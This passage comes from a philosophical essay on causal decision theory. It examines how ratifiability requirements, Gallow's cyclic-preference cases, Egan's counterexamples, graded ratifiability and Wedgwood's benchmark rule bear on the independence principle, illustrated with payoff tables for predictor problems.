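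Here, as in the Damascus problem, mixtures remove the conflict only if randomising costs nothing, and Skyrms warned that it might have a cost. If the predictor charges you $1 for randomising, your mixture is worth about $72 once you have settled on it, while taking shell 2 is worth about $73. No mixture is then ratifiable, so shell 1 is again the only ratifiable option, and you end up more than $70 worse off than if randomising were free.

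Even free mixtures do not remove every conflict. Harper is right that any problem with the structure of the three shells has a good ratifiable mixture. In that structure, shells 2 and 3 each look better once you have decided on the other. But a new option can look better once you have decided on shell 2 without shell 2 looking better once you have decided on the new option. An example keeps the first two shells as they were and replaces the third with a shell N.

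| | Predicts 1 | Predicts 2 | Predicts N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $2 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Shell N | $0.05 | $11 | $1 |

Shell N pays more than shell 2 whatever the prediction, so you cannot ratify shell 2 or any mixture that gives it a chance, because you would do better to transfer that chance to shell N. This leaves shell 1, shell N and mixtures of the two. If you are going to choose one of these, the predictor will have expected shell 1 or shell N, and in either case shell 1 holds twice as much as shell N. Shell 1 is therefore the only ratifiable option, pure or mixed.

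With only shells 1 and 2, Harper's rule still picks shell 2 unless you are about 99% sure that the predictor expected shell 1. Adding shell N, which you will not take, moves you from shell 2, with an expected $10, to shell 1, with an expected ten cents. Weirich's rule gives the same results, because shell N beats shell 2, shell 1 beats shell N, and nothing beats shell 1, so no series of improvements leads back to shell 2.

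The choices between pairs of shells form a cycle. You would take shell 2 over shell 1, shell N over shell 2, and shell 1 over shell N. Whichever shell you took from all three, you would reject it in one of the pairs. So anyone who accepts these three verdicts and thinks that one of the shells is a permissible choice from the full set has to give up the independence principle, whether or not they accept Harper's rule.

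### The same pattern in games

Harper links ratifiable strategies to equilibria, so a new strategy that makes an old one unratifiable should also be able to destroy an equilibrium. It is easy to construct a game in which this happens. In one such game, you run a workshop and must choose between simple and careful work, while a customer chooses between a small order and a large one. Neither of you sees the other's choice. Your payoff is listed first.

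| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Simple work | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Careful work | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| Skimping | 0.5, 1 | 11, 0 |

Without the last row, careful work and a large order form an equilibrium that is far better for both of you than simple work and a small order. Under Harper's rule, you should do careful work if the probability of a large order is above 1/11.

Suppose that you can also skimp, and that the customer knows it. Skimping gives you a higher payoff than careful work whatever the order, so the customer has no reason to expect careful work. The customer does better with a small order if you skimp or do simple work. If the order is small, you do better with simple work than by skimping. The only equilibrium left is simple work and a small order, with a payoff of 1 each. You would be much better off without the option to skimp, even though you never use it.

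The workshop case isn't paradoxical, because the opportunity to skimp affects what the customer can reasonably expect of you. It is therefore relevant in the ordinary sense, even though you don't take it. Similarly, once shell N is available, you can no longer settle on shell 2, because settling on it would give you a reason to take shell N instead.

An unplayed strategy can also keep an equilibrium from being ruled out. In Harper's game with the moves A, L and R, R belongs to no equilibrium. While R is in the table, player 2 has some reason to keep the reply r, which does better than l against R. Without R, r never does better than l and does worse against L, so l weakly dominates r. If player 2 then drops r, player 1 should play L and get 3, so A is no longer a sensible choice. A player who looks for dominated strategies will therefore find no reason to reject A in the full table, but will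 reject it once R is removed.

Harper avoids this by deleting every strategy that belongs to no equilibrium before he looks for dominated ones, so he gets L and l whether or not the original table includes R. He supports this order with two of Skyrms's results about players who learn by treating each round of deliberation as evidence. If they start by giving every strategy some probability, they can end up only at Nash equilibria, and only at strategies that are not weakly dominated. In the workshop, however, Harper's procedure would still delete careful work along with skimping, because skimping has already removed the equilibrium that careful work belonged to.

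### The argument of the 1991 article

Examples like these provide an argument from ratifiability against the independence principle. The version below is a reconstruction from Harper's other papers and Armendt's report of the joint work of 1987, not a paraphrase of the 1991 article.

1. If any of your options are ratifiable, you should choose one of them.
2. If several are ratifiable, you should choose the one with the highest causal utility.
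3. An alternative can make an option unratifiable even if the alternative is itself unratifiable.
4. Some pairs of problems differ only in that one of them contains an extra alternative of this kind, which disqualifies the option that you should otherwise have chosen.
5. So you should sometimes choose an option from a larger set that you should not choose from a smaller one, and the independence principle is false.

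The argument depends most on the first premise, because it lets the ratifiability test override the ranking. The second premise could use any other ranking that places shell 2 above shell 1. The third follows from the definition of ratifiability. The fourth is mostly arithmetic, but it also assumes that removing an option leaves you with the same choice among the others, and Gallow's defence of the independence principle depends on what that requires.

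There is a good case for requiring choices to be ratifiable. *Back to ratificationism?* describes a white box that, as far as you now know, is equally likely to contain $1,000,000 or $1. Its expected payoff is $500,000.50, far more than a black box could contain. But if you decide on the white box, you learn that the predictor has almost certainly put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black one. A theory that recommends the white box based on your earlier probabilities ignores what you learn from your own decision. *Back to ratificationism?* reports that adding a ratifiability requirement was a popular response to such problems in the early 1980s.

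The shell problem is the best case against the first premise, at least when you cannot randomise. If the predictor is right, the ratifiability requirement costs you at least $9.90 there compared with either option it excludes. Harper acknowledged that Wlodek Rabinowicz had built a defence of unrestricted causal utility around a similar example, but thought he could answer it with the ratifiable mixture. In the shell N problem, however, no mixture is ratifiable, so a defender of the first premise has to accept the ten cents.

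It is uncertain which example Eells and Harper used. The online archive PhilArchive lists their article as citing Harper's 1986 paper, which contains the three shells. The shells also fit Armendt's description of their 1987 example, in which only one of three options is ratifiable. But Eells and Harper faulted causal decision theory for recommending either of the other two, whereas Harper wanted you to randomise between shells 2 and 3. A problem like the one with shell N would suit their complaint better.

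Schwarz describes a problem with options A, B and C in which only A is stable. An agent may begin by assigning B or C a higher causal utility, but as she deliberates she becomes certain that she will choose A, and by then A has the highest utility. Schwarz concludes that people's choices do not directly reveal which options they rank higher by causal utility. He then asks how the choices an agent would make relate to her probabilities and utilities, and brings in Eells and Harper's article at this point. The independence principle bears on his question because, if someone's choices violate it, no fixed ranking of the options can account for all of them.

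The title and Harper's other papers don't show whether Eells and Harper rejected the principle, restricted it or tried to save it. They probably did not save it by abandoning ratifiability. Harper's rule puts ratifiability first. Weirich's rule allows unratifiable choices, and he notes that Eells had an intuition contrary to it in a problem similar to the three shells. Someone with these commitments could still accept a restricted principle, that a chosen option should remain choosable after other options are removed if the removal does not change which of the remaining options are ratifiable. Harper's rule satisfies that version as long as the removal also does not change how the remaining options rank by causal utility.

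## Whether to give up ratifiability or the independence principle

Giving up ratifiability would not by itself save the independence principle. Gallow derives a conflict from the much weaker assumption that you should take one of two options if it has the higher causal utility whichever of them you choose. Suppose you must choose one of three boxes, in which a predictor has left money or a bill. The predictor is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time.

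| | Predicts A | Predicts B | Predicts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

If only A and B are on offer, there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly expected C. Let a be your probability of taking A. Then

U(A) = 70a − 70

U(B) = 70a,

so B is worth $70 more than A whatever a is. In the same way, C beats B and A beats C. If any box is permissible when all three are on offer, it is therefore impermissible in one of the pairs, and the argument never mentions ratifiability.

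These preferences also cost you money. Suppose an assistant fetches the box for you. You ask for A, and the assistant offers to bring B instead for $60, with C no longer available. You pay because B is worth $70 more, although you could have asked for B for free at the start. The same thing happens whichever box you ask for, even if you know the offer is coming. The boxes break even on average, so you lose an average of $60 each time you play.

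You would even pay $60 to have B offered before A. If A comes first, you accept it, because refusing it would lead you to take C over B, and A beats C. If B comes first, you accept it, because refusing it would lead you to take A over C, and B beats A.

Causal theorists can't blame the predictor for these losses, as they do when two-boxers end up poorer, because someone indifferent between the boxes would refuse to pay and end up richer in the same circumstances.

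### Keeping ratifiability and restricting the principle

Gallow accepts the three verdicts about the pairs but denies that they violate the independence principle, properly understood. The principle applies only when one decision is contained in another, and removing an option does not always leave a decision contained in the original. Suppose your boss offers you soda or beer, and you choose soda so as not to look like a drunkard. If she had also offered whiskey, you might have chosen beer, because the whiskey changes what choosing either of the other drinks suggests about you. Since the comparison between soda and beer has changed, these choices do not violate the principle.

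The boxes are harder to explain away, because removing box C changes neither the payoffs of A and B nor the probability of each prediction given that you take one of them. One could require the probabilities of your own acts to stay the same too, but then the principle would apply only if you were certain not to take the extra option. Requiring fixed probabilities for the predictions instead avoids that problem, but these probabilities shift as you make up your mind, so merely deliberating would put you in a different decision. Gallow finds this hard to make sense of.

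Gallow proposes instead that an extra option is relevant if it creates a cycle of pairwise preferences with the existing options. Without C, you only have reason to prefer B to A. Adding C also gives you some reason to prefer A to B, because A is better than C and C is better than B, so the principle doesn't apply. Gallow accepts the losses as a tragedy of the commons within one person, whose earlier and later selves each choose rationally but cannot bind one another.

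This would help Harper with shell N, which forms a cycle with shells 1 and 2, but not with Skyrms's three shells if you cannot randomise. Shell 1 loses to each of the other two in pairwise choices, so adding shell 3 creates no cycle, and switching to shell 1 violates even the restricted principle.

Another of Gallow's examples is a problem for Harper's rule whether or not you can randomise. Boxes F and F* each hold $50 if the predictor expected you to take F or F*, and box G holds $60 if the predictor expected you to take G. Otherwise the boxes are empty. The predictor is 80% reliable, and you start out equally likely to take any box on offer.

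| Boxes on offer | U(F) | U(G) |
|---|---|---|
| F, F* and G | 30 | 24 |
| F and G | 25 | 30 |

Adding F*, a duplicate of F, has made F the better choice. There is no cycle, so the restricted principle applies, and ordinary causal decision theory violates it. Harper's rule also violates it, because F and G are both ratifiable and the rule ranks them by these same utilities. A defender of ratifiability could avoid this by ranking ratifiable options according to what each would be worth once chosen. G would then rank above F, by 48 to 40, with or without F*. This repair seems sensible, but it gives up the half of Harper's rule that ranks ratifiable options.

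### Giving up the ratifiability requirement

Rabinowicz's case for maximising unconditional causal utility, as Harper presented it, rests on problems like the three shells, in which the only ratifiable option is a poor one. *Back to ratificationism?* credits Skyrms with pointing out the difficulty and illustrates it with an example of its own, which uses the white and black boxes from the previous section. If the predictor expected you to open the black box, the white box holds $1,000,000 and the black box $2. You may now also open neither box and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw that, both boxes are empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option, yet opening either box would almost certainly get you at least a dollar.

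*Back to ratificationism?* defends the requirement by changing what counts as an option. Deliberation ends in a state of mind, and one possible state is being undecided between the two boxes. If we count that state as an option, it is ratifiable and much better than the cent. The post raises the worry that somebody might punish indecision, or that an agent might dislike leaving things open. Counting indecision as an option would also make no difference to shell N, where no mixture is ratifiable.

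The main difficulty for unconditional utility comes from a set of counterexamples to causal decision theory that Andy Egan published in 2007. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, discusses the one about Mary, who is considering shooting her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she will go through with it. But she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so most people who shoot miss.

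Some numbers will help, though they are not Egan's. Suppose that the probability that Mary would hit is 0.2 if she is going to shoot and 0.9 if she isn't, and let s be her probability of shooting. Then

U(shoot) = 8 − 14s.

If Mary thinks there is only a 10% chance that she will shoot, shooting is worth 6.6 and causal decision theory favours it. Once she has decided to shoot, shooting is worth −6. Egan says that shooting is plainly irrational, since she would be choosing what she confidently expects to make things worse.

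Armendt replies that Egan applies advice from one time to a decision made at another. Shooting was the better option given Mary's initial beliefs. As soon as she leans towards it, she has evidence of the lesion, and given her new beliefs causal decision theory recommends not shooting. I think this reply defeats the charge that the theory recommends shooting *while* she expects to miss, but it does not settle what she should do in the end.

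 Her deliberation comes to rest at s = 4/7, or about 57%, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0.

Joyce accepts that either act is then permissible. Mary may pick either one, even though she knows she will regret it, because if she shoots, she will expect to miss, and if she refrains, she will expect that she would have hit. Frank Arntzenius disagrees. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision, and proposes that people in Mary's position choose a mixture.

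Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius often miscalculates what a mixture is worth. Suppose an animal shelter tosses a coin and sends you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. But if you must bet on "dog" when Tom is a cat and on "cat" when Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose. You can't average the values of the two bets, because which one you make is correlated with which one wins. Similarly, if you toss a coin to choose between two cities and Death can foresee how it will land, each city may look worth −50 while tossing the coin is worth −100. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's view, which doesn't require the mixture to be a good option in its own right.

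Joyce's view handles the three shells well, since an agent who isn't already nearly certain of shell 1 ends up picking shell 2 or shell 3. But it still permits Mary to shoot, which Egan's informants thought clearly wrong. The independence principle also still fails on this view in Gallow's boxes, because the pairwise verdicts there follow from causal utility alone.

### Making ratifiability a matter of degree

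An option can fail to be ratifiable by a little or by a lot. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, and David James Barnett, in "Graded Ratifiability", both use this to choose between two options. The degree to which A is ratifiable against B is

U(A given A) − U(B given A),

and you should choose the option with the higher degree. In the Damascus problem with 5 added for staying, and a Death who is never wrong, staying scores −95 − 0 = −95 and leaving scores −100 − 5 = −105. Neither is ratifiable, but staying is closer, so you should stay.

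Gallow argues for this on the grounds that you can foresee what you will learn from your choice. When causal decision theory recommends Aleppo and then withdraws the recommendation because you have accepted it, it treats your decision as surprising news. You could have foreseen that news, so you should have taken it into account from the start. The comparison also doesn't depend on how likely you think you are to choose each option. It still favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is $1,000 better than taking one on either supposition.

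It doesn't always give Egan's answer, however. With the numbers above, shooting scores −6 for Mary and refraining scores −8, so she should shoot. If missing were worth −20 instead of −10, shooting would score −14 and refraining −7, so she should refrain. This dependence on the stakes is reasonable, but it means that Egan's intuition doesn't straightforwardly support the view.

With three options, the pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Barnett accepts cyclic preferences, but Gallow thinks they are irrational and proposes a procedure for removing them. You list the pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest, measuring strength by the difference between the two degrees, then work down the list and strike out any preference that would complete a cycle with those above it. The table applies this procedure to the shell problems from the previous section, assuming a perfect predictor.

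| Problem | Pairwise preferences, strongest first | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shells 1, 2 and 3 | 2 over 3 by $90; 3 over 1 by $19.90; 2 over 1 by $9.90 | Shell 2 |
| Shells 1, 2 and N | 2 over 1 by $9.90; N over 2 by $2; 1 over N by $1.05 | Shell N |

Skyrms's problem has no cycle. You take shell 2 whether or not shell 3 is available, as the independence principle requires, and you never settle for ten cents. In the problem with shell N, you strike out the preference for shell 1 over shell N and take shell N. This violates the original independence principle, since you would take shell 1 if only those two were available. It doesn't violate Gallow's restricted version, because the extra shell creates a cycle.

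The procedure has a more serious drawback. In a variant of the last problem, shell N holds $10.20 instead of $11 when the predictor expected shell 2, and shell 2 holds $0.90 instead of nothing when the predictor expected shell N. Shell N still pays more than shell 2 whatever the prediction, but the preference for it is now worth only $0.30. That makes it the weakest of the three preferences, so you discard it and choose shell 2. Gallow acknowledges that the theory sometimes favours an option that another beats in every state, and defends this as intuitive in particular cases. But the case for two-boxing rests largely on the claim that choosing such an option is irrational, so a causal theorist should be reluctant to allow exceptions.

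Rational pluralists raise a more general objection. They deny that maximising any single quantity always makes a choice rational. A pluralist could use causal utility in Newcomb's problem and something else in unstable problems like Mary's. They wouldn't need one formula for every case, but they would still have to say which quantity matters in which case, and adding an option might change which one matters.

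### Comparing options with a benchmark

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood starts from the thought that, since you cannot affect which state you are in, your choice should depend on how your options compare within that state, not on how good the state is. For each state, he takes the average value of the options as a benchmark and scores each option by how far its value is above or below that benchmark. He then weights each option's scores by the probabilities of the states given that you choose that option.

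In one of Egan's examples, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are sure that only a psychopath would press it. Pressing is worth −100 if you are a psychopath and 10 if you aren't, and not pressing is worth 0. Neither option is ratifiable. On Wedgwood's rule, pressing scores −50 and not pressing scores −5, so you should not press. These scores are half the options' degrees of ratifiability, which are −100 and −10. When there are only two options, Wedgwood's rule always agrees with choosing the option with the higher degree of ratifiability.

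When there are more options, the benchmark average can include dreadful acts that are always available, such as giving all your money to a politician you despise, and including them can reverse the ranking of the sensible options. One of Wedgwood's suggestions is to leave out any option that you are virtually certain not to choose, along with any option for which another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

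He shows that his approach must violate the independence principle, using three boxes and two states.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 |

Taking A or B gives state 2 a probability of 90%, and taking C gives state 1 a probability of 90%. When only two options are available, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When all three are available, you rule out A because C is never worse than A and sometimes better. B then beats C, so you take B. Without C, you would have taken A.

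Wedgwood doesn't regard this as a problem. He argues that choosing from two boxes and choosing from three are different situations, that nobody can be in both at once, and that a theory of rational choice needs to rank options only within the situation you are in. But he accepts that when you consider only some of your options, you should rank them as you would when considering all of them. His rule satisfies that requirement because the benchmark stays the same.

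This defence seems too quick. Morgenbesser's diner also faced two different menus, and we still want to know why the fish should matter. Wedgwood has to answer that an option is worth choosing partly because of how it compares with its alternatives. The three shells make that hard to accept. If you take shell 1, it beats the average shell by about seven cents. Shell 2 falls about $27 short of the average and shell 3 about $53 short. The simple version of the rule therefore picks shell 1, even though it picks shell 2 when shell 3 is absent. Here it gets you the same ten cents as the ratifiability requirement, which Wedgwood rejects.

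### The influence of the 1991 article

Eells and Harper's article seems to have had little influence on these proposals, though Schwarz does refer to it. Gallow's paper on cycles deals with nearly the same conflict and cites Harper's 1986 paper, but not the article. The earliest discussion Gallow lists of whether revised causal theories violate independence is Wedgwood's, which appeared 22 years after Eells and Harper's. Wedgwood cites Eells's 1982 book and Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper but doesn't discuss the article, perhaps partly because he came to the problem through Egan's counterexamples rather than through equilibrium in games.
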